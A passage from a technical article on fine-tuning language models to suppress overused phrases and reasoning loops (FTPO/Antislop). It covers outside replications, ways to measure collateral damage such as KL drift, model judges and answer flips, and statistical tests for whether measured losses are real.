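Benchmark scores rose as the loops disappeared, and Liquid AI attributes the gain entirely to the reduction in looping. It argues that the model learns no mathematics or programming from the training data, so the model must now be reaching answers it could already produce. The effect of temperature fits this explanation. Before training, LFM2.5-2.6B scored better at higher temperatures, where it looped less. After training, it did best near greedy decoding and worse at a temperature of 1.0.

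This is a convincing explanation for most of the gain. But it doesn't show that the rest of the model is unharmed, because a large gain on problems that used to end in loops could hide a small loss on the others. The most useful check would be to measure the score on problems where the original model never looped.

Liquid AI's post has no comparison with DPO. Its earlier report, *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, gives loop rates for a smaller model trained with a conventional pipeline: 14.98% after supervised fine-tuning, 4.32% after DPO and 0.36% after reinforcement learning. The models and prompts differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that a pipeline without FTPO can bring loops down to a similar level. The case for Antidoom is mostly that it takes less work and compute, since Liquid AI says that reinforcement learning needs carefully calibrated rewards and compute-intensive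 sampling during training.

### Attempts by other developers

A team other than FTPO's inventors has also used it. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a short FTPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, intended to reduce loops. The team applied it to six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, using the same objective and optimiser settings for all of them. This adoption suggests that the method is practical at that scale, though it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

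The most detailed outside test is jiguack's partial replication, reported in *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, the page for an independently trained version of Qwen3.5-9B. The page first reported results on 100 mathematics problems, 70 of which had also supplied training pairs. In August 2026 jiguack withdrew those results and tested again on 153 problems that had supplied no training data. The table shows the results when the models could write up to about 32,000 tokens.

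| | Correct answers | Answers with loops | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before FTPO | 72.5% | 57.5% | 15,671 |
| After FTPO | 86.9% | 34.0% | 8,401 |

Training fixed 25 answers and broke 3. A split that uneven would arise by chance about once in 37,000 comparisons, so the gain in accuracy is unlikely to be luck. The reduction in loops was real but much smaller than Liquid AI's. The model stopped looping on 46 problems and started looping on 10.

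Several differences could explain the shortfall. The model was larger and ran at reduced numerical precision, and jiguack used 5,361 training pairs, compared with the 20,000 Liquid AI collected. Some of the loops were long cycles of the model rechecking its work, which may be harder to break than a short repeated phrase. In 18 of the 153 untrained runs, the model found the correct answer and then kept rechecking until it ran out of space. Those runs count as correct, so accuracy alone understates the amount of looping.

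jiguack also tried the fix that most people would reach for first, a repetition penalty, which makes recently used tokens less probable during decoding. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it cut loops from 48.4% to 12.4% with no training at all. The best FTPO version cut them only to 19.6%. But accuracy was 63.4% with the penalty and 68.0% with FTPO, so FTPO did better at turning unfinished attempts into correct answers. Using both brought loops down to 7.2% and accuracy up to 69.9%. The penalty was the better suppressor, and a study that measured only loops would have picked it.

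These runs don't show how long to train. One version stopped at 60% preference accuracy after 35 steps and another at 80% after 130 steps. With the shorter limit, the 130-step run had fewer loops (19.6% against 26.8%) and almost the same accuracy, so training well past Liquid AI's 35% did no obvious harm. With the longer limit, the 130-step run solved one fewer problem out of 30, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Two training runs with identical settings and the same random seed also differed by 6 points on a 100-problem test, so differences of a few points between single runs, including some in *Antislop*'s tables, may be noise.

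An attempt to use FTPO on German marketing copy was less successful. *gemma-3-12b-it-antislop-de* (2026), the hosting company Featherless' summary of a model by the developer PhilflowIO, describes training the same base model that Paech and colleagues used. The original Gemma produced 38.6 listed phrases per 1,000 tokens. A system prompt against clichés reduced this to 21.0 without training, and the trained model with the same prompt reached 6.3.

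However, the trained model's sentence structure got worse, and it made occasional grammatical errors. In blind comparisons, language-model judges consistently preferred the original model with the prompt. Featherless recommends the trained version only where a human editor will revise the text. It warns that the model goes back to its old habits without the system prompt, so in this case much of the suppression depended on the prompt.

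This account is second-hand and gives little detail about the training, and a test that counted one group of related clichés used only 36 texts, so it is weak evidence against FTPO in general. But of these outside attempts, only this one tried to suppress style, as *Antislop* did, and it did not reproduce the finding that writing quality stays intact.

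## What to measure when looking for collateral damage

A count of listed phrases made the German marketing model look like a success, but it couldn't show that the model's sentences had got worse. Every measure misses some kinds of damage. Those that take the least effort compare the trained model's probabilities with the reference model's, while those that take more involve generating text with the trained model and examining it.

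### Probabilities on fixed text

The most direct measure of drift runs both models over the same text and averages the KL divergence across all $N$ positions:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_n)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n)\big)$$

Here $x_n$ is the text before position $n$. The measure counts any change in the predictions, including the intended one. In the four-token example, the divergence at that position is 2.1 once FTPO has put B safely ahead of A, even though nothing has gone wrong. A developer should therefore measure drift on text where the predictions ought to stay the same.

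That text should vary in how closely it resembles the training text. *PreUnlearn* (2026), a study of side effects in unlearning, found that damage shrinks with distance from the forgotten material but does not disappear. For a list compiled from stories, nearby text would be other fiction, and distant text would be computer code or legal prose.

An average can hide rare failures. If one position in 1,000 has a divergence of 5 and the rest haven't changed, $D$ is 0.005, the same as if every position had a divergence of 0.005, which is probably harmless. Reporting the worst 1% of positions alongside the average would distinguish the two cases.

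Perplexity needs only the probability of each word $w_n$ that actually comes next:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(w_n \mid x_n)\Big)$$

On text sampled from the reference model, the expected rise in log-perplexity equals the KL divergence between the reference and trained models. On human text, the change in log-perplexity tracks the divergence less closely, and perplexity can fall while the model drifts, for example because training against clichés has brought its predictions closer to human writing. Perplexity on the trained model's own output is misleading because repetitive loops are easy to predict and so have low perplexity.

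Logit drift is most informative when measured separately for chosen, rejected and other tokens, as in Paech and colleagues' ablations. These measurements need correcting for any uniform shift by subtracting the average logit change in the other tokens from the changes in the chosen and rejected ones.

| FTPO setting | Writing quality | Chosen, relative to others | Rejected, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
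| Tether of 0.4 | 69.7 | +1.11 | −1.57 |
| Default | 67.9 | +1.49 | −3.67 |
| No tether on chosen and rejected | 39.7 | +0.26 | −5.14 |
| Margin of 16 | 19.6 | +1.83 | −6.67 |

After the correction, the runs with larger falls in the rejected token also have worse writing, which wasn't true of the raw figures. With four runs, this pattern could be due to chance. The correction also shows that without the tether, the chosen tokens hardly gained on the rest of the vocabulary, so much of the freed probability may have gone to tokens nobody selected.

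The average for the other tokens is not enough by itself to detect damage, since it barely differed between the healthy default run and the one that collapsed. A root mean square or a high percentile would be more useful.

The remaining internal measure is the change in log-probability of whole responses unrelated to the training data. The damage in Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run showed up in this measure, even though the gap between preferred and rejected responses looked excellent. Longer responses have larger totals, so the figures need to be divided by length. A fall of 27.55 log units over 100 tokens would make each token about 24% less probable on average. The original model's own answers to unrelated prompts are good responses to test, because a fall in their log-probability means the model has become less likely to produce fluent text it used to generate.

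### How well drift predicts lost ability

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that drift comes close to reliably predicting lost ability. A reliable predictor would let developers skip most of the slower tests. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks. A curve based on the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. They measured that divergence on prompts from the new task, not on unrelated text.

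In a small image classifier that could be trained to convergence, the same divergence measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how it was measured, and changes in the hidden activations for 52% to 55%. When the classifier was trained on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, it forgot less than with any other method tested. This result is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation is.

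One of the paper's comparisons is close to suppression. On the science questions, SimPO with wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning caused less, whether or not it penalised wrong answers. The amount of forgetting depended on whether the training text came from the model's current output. Pairs collected once for FTPO fall in between, because they come from the model's own output but were generated before training.

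The later paper *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between divergence and lost performance on other tasks, with a correlation of only 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. Sometimes the version with the larger divergence lost less performance. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on MMLU questions, one version had a divergence of 39.3 and a 34.6% drop on other tasks, while another had a divergence of 48.4 and a 28.9% drop.

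The scale also varies with the task. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a drop of 14.0% at a divergence of 3.0 after one kind of training, and 19.5% at a divergence of 896 after another. A developer therefore can't apply one project's safe limit to the next.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports correlations ranging from +0.54 to −0.55, depending on the model, the training documents and the ability tested. Each correlation came from six runs, too few to be conclusive. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise treats output divergence as an incomplete predictor and instead measures damage to the model's internal circuits.

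None of these studies suppressed preferred words, so the safest use of drift in a suppression run is probably to choose, among checkpoints that suppress equally well, the one that has drifted least. The other tests are still needed when drift is low.

### Short answers and long stories

MMLU questions have four answer options. The usual software gives the model a question and checks which option it assigns the highest probability, so a model can get full marks without being able to write a sentence.

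In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), Phi-3-mini still scored 57.2% on MMLU after gradient ascent on facts about ten famous people, down from 63.4%. But its win rate against the original model on ordinary requests was 0.01, where 0.5 would mean equal quality. In the paper's other experiment, two unlearning methods left Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same MMLU score, 57.7%, but win rates of 0.10 and 0.48.

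Guessing gives 25% on such a test, so *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) rescales the score to make 25% count as zero:

$$\bar R = \frac{R - 0.25}{1 - 0.25}$$

By this measure, the Phi-3-mini model kept 84% of its original score instead of 90%. The lower figure is fairer, but it still doesn't show that the model had stopped producing usable answers.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in *Antislop*. When the model was trained with DPO on 8,000 patterns, its MMLU score fell only from 59.0% to 57.1%, but its long-story score fell from 51.3 to 26.9. Someone choosing by MMLU would have picked it over the FTPO model trained on 2,000 patterns, which scored 55.9% on MMLU but 47.5 on long stories.

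Long output gives a small fault more chances to appear. Suppose that at each token the model has a fixed, independent chance of falling into a loop it can't leave. If that chance is $\varepsilon$, a text of $n$ tokens fails with probability

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n \approx 1 - e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

The table shows what happens if training raises $\varepsilon$ tenfold.

| Length of output | Failures at 1 in 200,000 tokens | Failures at 1 in 20,000 tokens |
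|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.0005% | 0.005% |
| 200 tokens | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.5% | 5% |
| 30,000 tokens | 14% | 78% |

A multiple-choice test couldn't detect this change, and a school mathematics test would barely register it, yet most stories of 30,000 tokens would fail.

A model's errors depend on one another and often compound, because it predicts each token from what it has already written. An odd sentence makes another odd sentence more likely, and a repeated phrase makes further repetition more likely. Multiple-choice questions don't measure this effect because they consist entirely of human text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. KL and perplexity measured on fixed text have the same weakness.

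Length is only part of the explanation for the *Antislop* result. The training examples came from stories, so any writing test was closer to the training data than MMLU was. DPO's score fell by 19% even on the shorter stories, compared with 48% on the long ones. The larger drop on long stories is consistent with errors building up, but the two tests also used different judges and scales.

### Loops and variety

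Counting loops is the easiest check on long output, and Liquid AI's rule for detecting them is simple and reproducible. The rule can miss a model that keeps rechecking its work in slightly different words, so a developer should also record how many answers reach the length limit without finishing.

*Unlearning That Lasts* measures repetition using the entropy of two-word and three-word sequences. A page of one repeated word scores zero, and varied text scores high. The original Llama model scored 637, and the version with the 0.10 win rate scored 101.

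Averages can hide loops here too. Another version in that experiment scored 600, only 6% below the original, but had a win rate of 0.36. The paper attributes low win rates like this one largely to answers that repeat single tokens. The share of answers containing a loop would have been easier to interpret.

Lexical diversity is a related measure. The simplest version is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, which penalises long texts because they repeat more words. Paech and colleagues averaged several measures meant to correct for this. One is the share of distinct words in a moving 500-word window, another is an estimate of how many distinct words a random sample would contain, and others are counts of distinct sequences of one to three words.

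All these counts can be high for gibberish. Shuffling the words of a good story would leave the number of distinct words unchanged and probably increase the number of distinct word pairs. In another experiment in *Unlearning That Lasts*, a DPO-trained model scored 722 for sequence entropy, above the original's 708, but its win rate was only 0.20. So a fall in diversity is a useful warning, but a steady or rising score is little evidence that the model is undamaged.

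Measuring diversity within each story also doesn't detect repetition between stories, since a thousand varied stories can all have a heroine called Nadia. Mozo Quesada and colleagues detect this by measuring the chance that two randomly drawn characters share a name. The same calculation works for opening sentences or favourite verbs.

### Model judges

Only a reader can tell whether a text makes sense, and most studies use another language model as the reader. Paech and colleagues had GPT-5 give each story six scores from 0 to 20, with instructions to be critical. Pairwise comparison is the main alternative. *Unlearning That Lasts* had a judge score the original and trained models' answers to the same request, and calculated

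$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}}$$

Model judges tend to favour longer answers, their choice can depend on which answer comes first, and they may prefer writing like their own. Comparing answers of similar length and showing each pair in both orders reduces the first two biases. Using judges from different developers helps with the third, though they might still favour the same clichés, since many models overuse the same words.

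The judge's instructions matter as much as the choice of judge. Mouiche and Bahi told their judge to compare meaning, and it picked an answer that kept repeating itself as the winner. *ICU-Bench* (2026), a test of repeated unlearning in models that handle images and text, avoids this problem with a separate score from 0 to 2 for fluency and readability. With most methods, that score declined as the researchers removed more batches of information.

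A judge's ratings also need to be checked against human ratings on the same kind of task. *Unlearning That Lasts* compared one of its judges with human ratings on 360 answers and found near-perfect agreement. But that judge decided whether an answer contained a particular fact, so this result doesn't show that a model can recognise dull prose.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) treats a win rate below 0.5 as damage and does not penalise a higher one. This is sensible when the training isn't meant to improve the answers. Suppression, however, may improve the text by removing clichés and worsen it by making the plot incoherent, and the two effects can cancel out in the win rate.

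For this reason, the original model with the backtracking sampler switched on makes a better comparison, because its stories lack the listed phrases too.

### Testing the suppressed words

A suppressed word should become rare in ordinary writing but remain available when the text needs it. Paech and colleagues tested this by asking for a story that includes a banned phrase. They ran the test on models trained with FTPO and DPO, and on the sampler. Scores should be compared with the original model's, since it may also use the phrase less often than the prompt asks.

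Following an explicit instruction to use a phrase is easier than predicting a word from context alone, because the instruction contains the phrase. To test the harder case, a developer can collect human-written sentences that contain the word and measure the probability the model assigns to it at the point where the writer used it. For a word like "Wait" or " the", a large drop after training would mean that the training's effects have spread beyond loops.

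The target for each word should be the rate at which people use it, not zero. According to *Antislop*'s baseline, gemma-3-12b used "shimmered" 2,882 times as often as people do. Cutting its use by 92% would still leave it at about 230 times the human rate, while the same cut to a word the model uses five times as often as people do would leave that word at 0.4 times the human rate. An overall suppression figure doesn't show either outcome, so each word's rate should be compared separately with the human rate for that word.

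FTPO trains against only the first token of each unwanted phrase, and other words may share that token, like the "cat" in "catatonic". The listed two- and three-word sequences often begin with an ordinary word, such as "voice" in "voice barely above a whisper" or "heart" in the phrase about a heart hammering against ribs.

The training pairs reject these tokens only in particular contexts, which should limit how far the suppression spreads to other contexts. The developer can easily check this by measuring the probability of "cat", "voice" and "heart" in ordinary human-written sentences before and after training, and doing the same for equally common words that begin none of the listed phrases. If the probabilities of the first group have fallen further than those of the second, the suppression has spread.

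Running *Antislop*'s overuse ranking again on the trained model's stories shows which new phrases the model overuses in place of the banned ones. The pipeline generates stories at least twice, and according to its configuration file, further rounds can catch overused phrases that emerge after the first ban. But the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list allow no additions after the first round, so the suppression rate for the model trained on that list doesn't measure replacement phrases.

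Small variations on banned words should be counted separately. Paech and colleagues cite earlier research in which translation models got around banned words with slight misspellings or related forms. *Antislop*'s lists have separate entries for "flickered", "flicker" and "flickering", so a model could satisfy a ban on one by using another.

Instruction-following and refusals need testing even when the training data is unrelated to them. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on invented news articles. The model's instruction-following score fell from 80.7 to 65.8, its mathematics score from 49.9 to 24.5 and its coding score from 78.7 to 69.5. Its score on a harder version of MMLU fell less, from 42.9 to 38.3.

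The abilities that suffered most were generally those the model had gained after its initial training, when its developers turned it into an assistant. Across the tests, the correlation between this gain and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. In *Retaining by Doing*, supervised training on a number puzzle cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 in conversation from 41.6% to zero. Both experiments taught models new material instead of suppressing words, but their results are a good reason to test assistant skills as well as general knowledge.

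Training can also make a model refuse less often when nobody intended it to, as in Razin and colleagues' DPO experiment. A refusal test needs both harmful requests and harmless requests that sound alarming, since a model can fail by answering the harmful ones or refusing the harmless ones. Paech and colleagues' published results include neither a refusal test nor a general instruction-following test.

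### Retained utility in unlearning research

Unlearning researchers usually measure collateral damage in two ways. They check whether the model can still answer questions from a retain set, the material it was supposed to keep, and they run general benchmarks. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) lists MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and ARC as the common choices. Researchers often run all four as multiple-choice tests, which gives the other three the same weakness as MMLU.

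Tests for collateral damage can be too easy to pass. *CALIBURN* (2026) measures utility with MMLU and counts it as preserved if performance falls by no more than 15%. All three of *Antislop*'s DPO models would pass this test, including the one whose long-story score fell by almost half.

Scores on the retain set can be misleading because many benchmarks use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the expected answer. It gives a correct answer a lower score for using different words and can give a wrong answer a high score for using similar ones. *Unlearning That Lasts* found that ROUGE-L agreed poorly with human ratings, and that replacing it with a model judge changed the ranking of methods on one benchmark.

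The choice of retain set can also make a method look less damaging than it is. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that utility falls less when the retained material resembles the forgotten material, and that TOFU's retain set is very similar to what the model must forget. *SoK* recommends testing a model on the suite its developer normally uses before a release, rather than only on the unlearning benchmark.

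Other critics object to dividing information neatly into what to forget and what to keep. Thaker and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that properties shared by many benchmarks can produce misleading signs of progress. As *FAME* (2025) summarises their argument, results become unreliable when a question depends on both forgotten and retained information. *FAME* also describes BLUR, a 2025 benchmark in which the two sets can overlap, as they often do in practice.

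Suppression always involves this kind of overlap, because a listed word like "tapestry" is sometimes the right one. A retain set for suppression should therefore include many passages where the listed words belong, as well as passages that don't contain them.

### A test battery for the story model

The table lists tests for a developer who has trained gemma-3-12b against a set of words and phrases that includes "Elara", "tapestry" and "voice barely above a whisper". The tests are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive, so a badly damaged model should fail before the long-story tests begin. The developer also needs to run every test on the original model.

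| Test | What to use | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Human fiction, essays and code, plus the original model's answers to unrelated prompts | Large KL in the worst 1% of positions, or unrelated answers losing probability |
| Shared first tokens | Human sentences containing "voice" and other first tokens, with equally common control words | A larger fall than for the control words |
| Words in their place | Essays on weaving, or stories that already have a character called Elara | The model avoids the word or renames the character |
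| Requested use | A 500-word story with the phrase exactly three times | Fewer correct uses than the original model |
| General abilities | MMLU, written mathematics, coding and instruction-following | A fall in any of them, even if the average holds |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones with alarming words | More harmful answers or more needless refusals |
| Replacements | A fresh overuse ranking and name-sharing rate from 1,000 new stories | New favourites, or one name taking over from "Elara" |
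| Long stories | Multi-turn stories of about 30,000 tokens, compared with the original model using the sampler | More stories with loops, or a win rate below 0.5 |

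## Deciding whether a measured loss is real

After FTPO training on 2,000 patterns, gemma-3-12b scored 1.2 points lower on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Suppressing those patterns may have caused the drop, but it could also come from fine-tuning of any kind, random variation in that training run, or the choice of test questions. A developer needs a comparison that can separate these causes, and enough questions to detect a loss that matters.

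### Comparing methods at equal suppression

A method that suppresses less usually looks safer because it has changed the model less. Paech and colleagues stopped training FTPO and DPO at the same preference accuracy, not at the same suppression rate. On the 2,000-pattern list, DPO suppressed less than FTPO, which favoured it in the comparison, but it still did more damage.

The DPO run with $\beta = 1.0$ is harder to interpret. It did almost no harm but suppressed only about 75% of the patterns, and an FTPO run stopped at 75% would probably have done little harm too. The two methods may therefore be equally safe at that level, and FTPO may be able to suppress more patterns before damage starts.

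The most complete way to compare methods is to plot each one's damage against its suppression over a range of settings or training lengths. Unlearning researchers do something similar. *TOFU* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of invented authors, tracks each method's forgetting and utility through training, and *Unlearning That Lasts* traces the trade-off by varying the weight on the retain loss. If two methods' curves cross, the better method depends on how much suppression the developer wants.

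Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, match models after training by mixing the old weights $\theta_0$ with the new weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Wang and colleagues lower $\alpha$ until the model recovers its performance on the material to be kept, then compare how much it has forgotten. In one comparison, gradient ascent had forgotten more but NPO had retained more, so neither was clearly better. After retention was matched, NPO had forgotten more. They also found that careful tuning could make some older methods match or outperform newer ones, so each method in a comparison should get the same tuning effort. *GRU* (2025) uses the same technique to compare methods at 85%, 90% and 95% retention.

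To compare damage at equal suppression without retraining, a developer could scale down each LoRA adapter until every model suppresses, say, 80% of the patterns. A scaled-down adapter may behave differently from one that stopped training earlier, so the developer should check the result with a real training run.

### Controls

The original model has to be run through the same tests as the trained model, on the same software and hardware. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Different software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%. Rounding errors cause these switches, even at temperature 0. Testing the original model twice shows how much change to expect when the weights haven't changed.

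Running the tests on a deliberately damaged model also shows whether they can detect harm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a design that includes both kinds of check. For suppression, the damaged model could be one trained using FTPO with a margin of 16, which is known to collapse.

Neither check separates the harm of suppression from that of fine-tuning. To separate them, the developer can train another copy of the original model on neutral pairs, with the same prompts, number of examples, adapter and training steps. Each pair comes from a position where two acceptable tokens are about equally likely and neither is on the list, and the developer rejects one at random. The difference between the original model and this control estimates the harm from fine-tuning, and the difference between the control and the suppressed model estimates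 the harm from pushing down preferred tokens.

The control also shows losses caused by incidental details of the training setup. For example, Paech and colleagues' pipeline, in its published configuration, trains the adapter on a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits and then saves a merged 16-bit model. Any loss from that mismatch would appear in the control too.

The tokens in a neutral pair start with almost equal logits, so FTPO's preference term switches off after the gap widens by about 2 logits, compared with 9.6 in the tapestry example. Later training steps would then do little. A second control with a larger margin could move the logits as far as suppression does and test whether the distance alone causes the harm. Paech and colleagues report no neutral control, so fine-tuning itself may account for some of the losses they measured.

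### Standard errors for the published scores

If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It measures how much the score would typically vary if the test had used other questions of the same kind. For the difference between two models, the simplest method adds the squared errors:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

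On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the original model scored 88.8% and the DPO model scored 84.7%. The standard error of the difference is 1.32 points, so the fall of 4.1 points is 3.1 standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference of two standard errors or more about one time in twenty.

| Model | GSM8K change (points) | In standard errors | MMLU change (points) | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
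| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | −1.2 | 1.0 | −3.1 | 5.3 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −2.5 | 4.2 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | +0.1 | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | −4.1 | 3.1 | −4.9 | 8.3 |
| DPO, 4,000 | −2.7 | 2.1 | −4.1 | 6.9 |
| DPO, 8,000 | −2.4 | 1.9 | −1.9 | 3.2 |

The MMLU figures are calculated for all 14,042 test questions, but the paper doesn't state whether the evaluation used them all. If it used fewer than about 1,950, FTPO's 3.1-point drop would be less than two standard errors.

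The formula also treats questions as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that related questions, such as several about one passage, carry less information than the same number of independent ones. On one reading test, accounting for this tripled the standard error. MMLU groups its questions by subject, so its true standard errors may be larger than those in the table.

Scoring choices can matter more than any of this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Every model in a comparison therefore needs the same extraction rule.

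### Differences between training runs

These standard errors treat the trained model as fixed. They don't allow for the different model that another training run would produce.

The three FTPO runs changed the MMLU score by −3.1, −2.5 and +0.2 points. The standard deviation of these changes is 1.8 points, about three times the standard error from question sampling. If we treat the runs as repeats of one experiment, the average fall is 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 6.2 to a gain of 2.6. A fall of five standard errors in one model is therefore good evidence about that model but weak evidence about FTPO in general.

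The runs weren't true repeats, because each used a different list. DPO scored 1.8, 1.6 and 2.1 points below FTPO on the three lists. Independent random variation in each run would rarely give such even differences, so the variation in scores across lists probably comes from something the paired runs shared, such as the training examples or their order. A repeat should therefore rebuild the training set as well as change the random seed.

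Sharing the data also makes the two methods easier to compare. FTPO scores an average of 1.8 points higher on MMLU, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 2.5, even though there are only three pairs of runs.

Results also vary from run to run in other kinds of training. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found sizable differences when only the random seed changed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 (a standard deviation of 4.3 points) across five seeds on one language-understanding task.

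Singh compared two methods of compressing a model by storing its weights at lower precision, and repeated the comparison with five random samples of the text used to calibrate them. In five of eight combinations of model and test, which method scored better depended on the sample. On MMLU, scores varied between samples by 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from sampling the questions.

If 1.8 points is a typical spread for FTPO, it would take about 20 runs to show that its average fall is below one point, no matter how many questions each model answered. A researcher needs evidence from repeated runs like these to claim that a method is safe, but a developer releasing one model only needs to test that model on enough questions.

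### Pairing the answers and counting flips

Both models answer the same questions, and comparing their answers one by one is more informative than comparing totals. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the original model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the trained model gets right. If there is no real difference, then

$$\text{fall} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

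Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the fall. Kübler and colleagues use the exact one-sided McNemar test. If training did no net harm, each changed answer is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so $b$ behaves like the number of heads in $b + c$ fair coin tosses.

FTPO's 1.2-point fall on GSM8K is a net loss of about 16 questions. Whether that is convincing evidence of a real loss depends on how many answers changed, which the published scores don't show.

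| Answers that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Chance of a split this uneven or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28 | 12 | 0.8% |
| 7.7% | 59 | 43 | 7% |
| 15% | 107 | 91 | 14% |

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call these changes flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. In their tests, compression usually changed accuracy by no more than two points, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The gains and losses nearly cancelled because a model is less sure of its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of them. One 4-bit version of Llama2-70b changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones, and some of the changed wrong answers became right.

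Singh found the same cancellation in a large set of public results. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got a different set of questions right.

Researchers disagree about whether flips are a sign of damage. Dutta and colleagues argue that they are, because compressed models with many flips also gave worse answers in open conversation. Kübler and colleagues reply that flips occur even when the model is unchanged. They also compared two compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B with flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%. Accuracy was unchanged in one and fell by 0.8 points in the other, so you can't tell from a flip rate whether a model has got worse.

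Suppression isn't supposed to change mathematics answers. If far more answers change between the original and trained models than between two runs of the original, the training has affected more than its target, even if the score stays the same. The developer can then look for harm in longer output.

When models sample their answers, some flips are due to chance. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to easy, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. He advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose, because that changes the behaviour being tested. Loop rates, for example, depend strongly on temperature.

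### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The drop in GSM8K score after FTPO training was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 1.3. The real loss could therefore be almost as large as the 4.1 points lost with DPO.

Small tests often miss real losses. Suppose training lowers a model's true score from 88.8% to 83.8%, and the developer compares the totals on 100 questions. The difference would fail to reach significance about four times in five. If "not significant" counted as safe, a developer could pass more easily by asking fewer questions.

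A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer chooses a tolerance $m$, the largest fall that would be acceptable, and starts from the assumption that the real fall is at least that large. The model passes only if

$$\text{fall} + 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE} < m$$

A model whose real fall equals the tolerance then has a 5% chance of passing, and one with a larger fall has less. To give a model with no real loss an 80% chance of passing, the test needs

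$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, f}{m^2}$$

questions, where $f$ is the share of answers that flip. Singh found typical flip rates of 14.0% on MMLU and 7.7% on GSM8K in compressed models. With a tolerance of one point, MMLU needs

$$n = \frac{2.487^2 \times 0.140}{0.01^2} \approx 8{,}656$$

questions, and GSM8K needs about 4,700. MMLU has enough, but GSM8K has only 1,319. Doubling the tolerance to two points divides the requirement by four, to 2,164 and 1,184.

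Singh gives these counts for an equivalence test, which has to rule out a rise as well as a fall. His formula gives such a test only about a 60% chance of passing with these counts, and an 80% chance would take about 12,000 MMLU questions. The counts are right for the one-sided test here, but they assume that accuracy doesn't really fall. If it falls by half a point, a one-point tolerance needs four times as many questions, which is more than MMLU has. Suppression may also flip more or fewer answers than compression does, so a developer should measure the flip rate first.

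On the published figures, the FTPO model trained on 8,000 patterns passes a one-point tolerance on MMLU if the evaluation used the full test. It doesn't pass on GSM8K, where its score rose by 0.1 points but a true fall of up to 1.9 points is still consistent with the data. Using more mathematics questions, or several answers to each, would narrow this range. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for shorter reasoning, averages five evaluation runs per question before testing for equivalence within two points.

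Researchers must set the tolerance before they see the results, and base it on what users would notice. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models' scores differed significantly between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, but all four models counted as equivalent under a 10-point tolerance. With that tolerance, all three DPO models would probably count as equivalent on MMLU and GSM8K too. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none stated a numerical tolerance in advance.

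### Several tests at once

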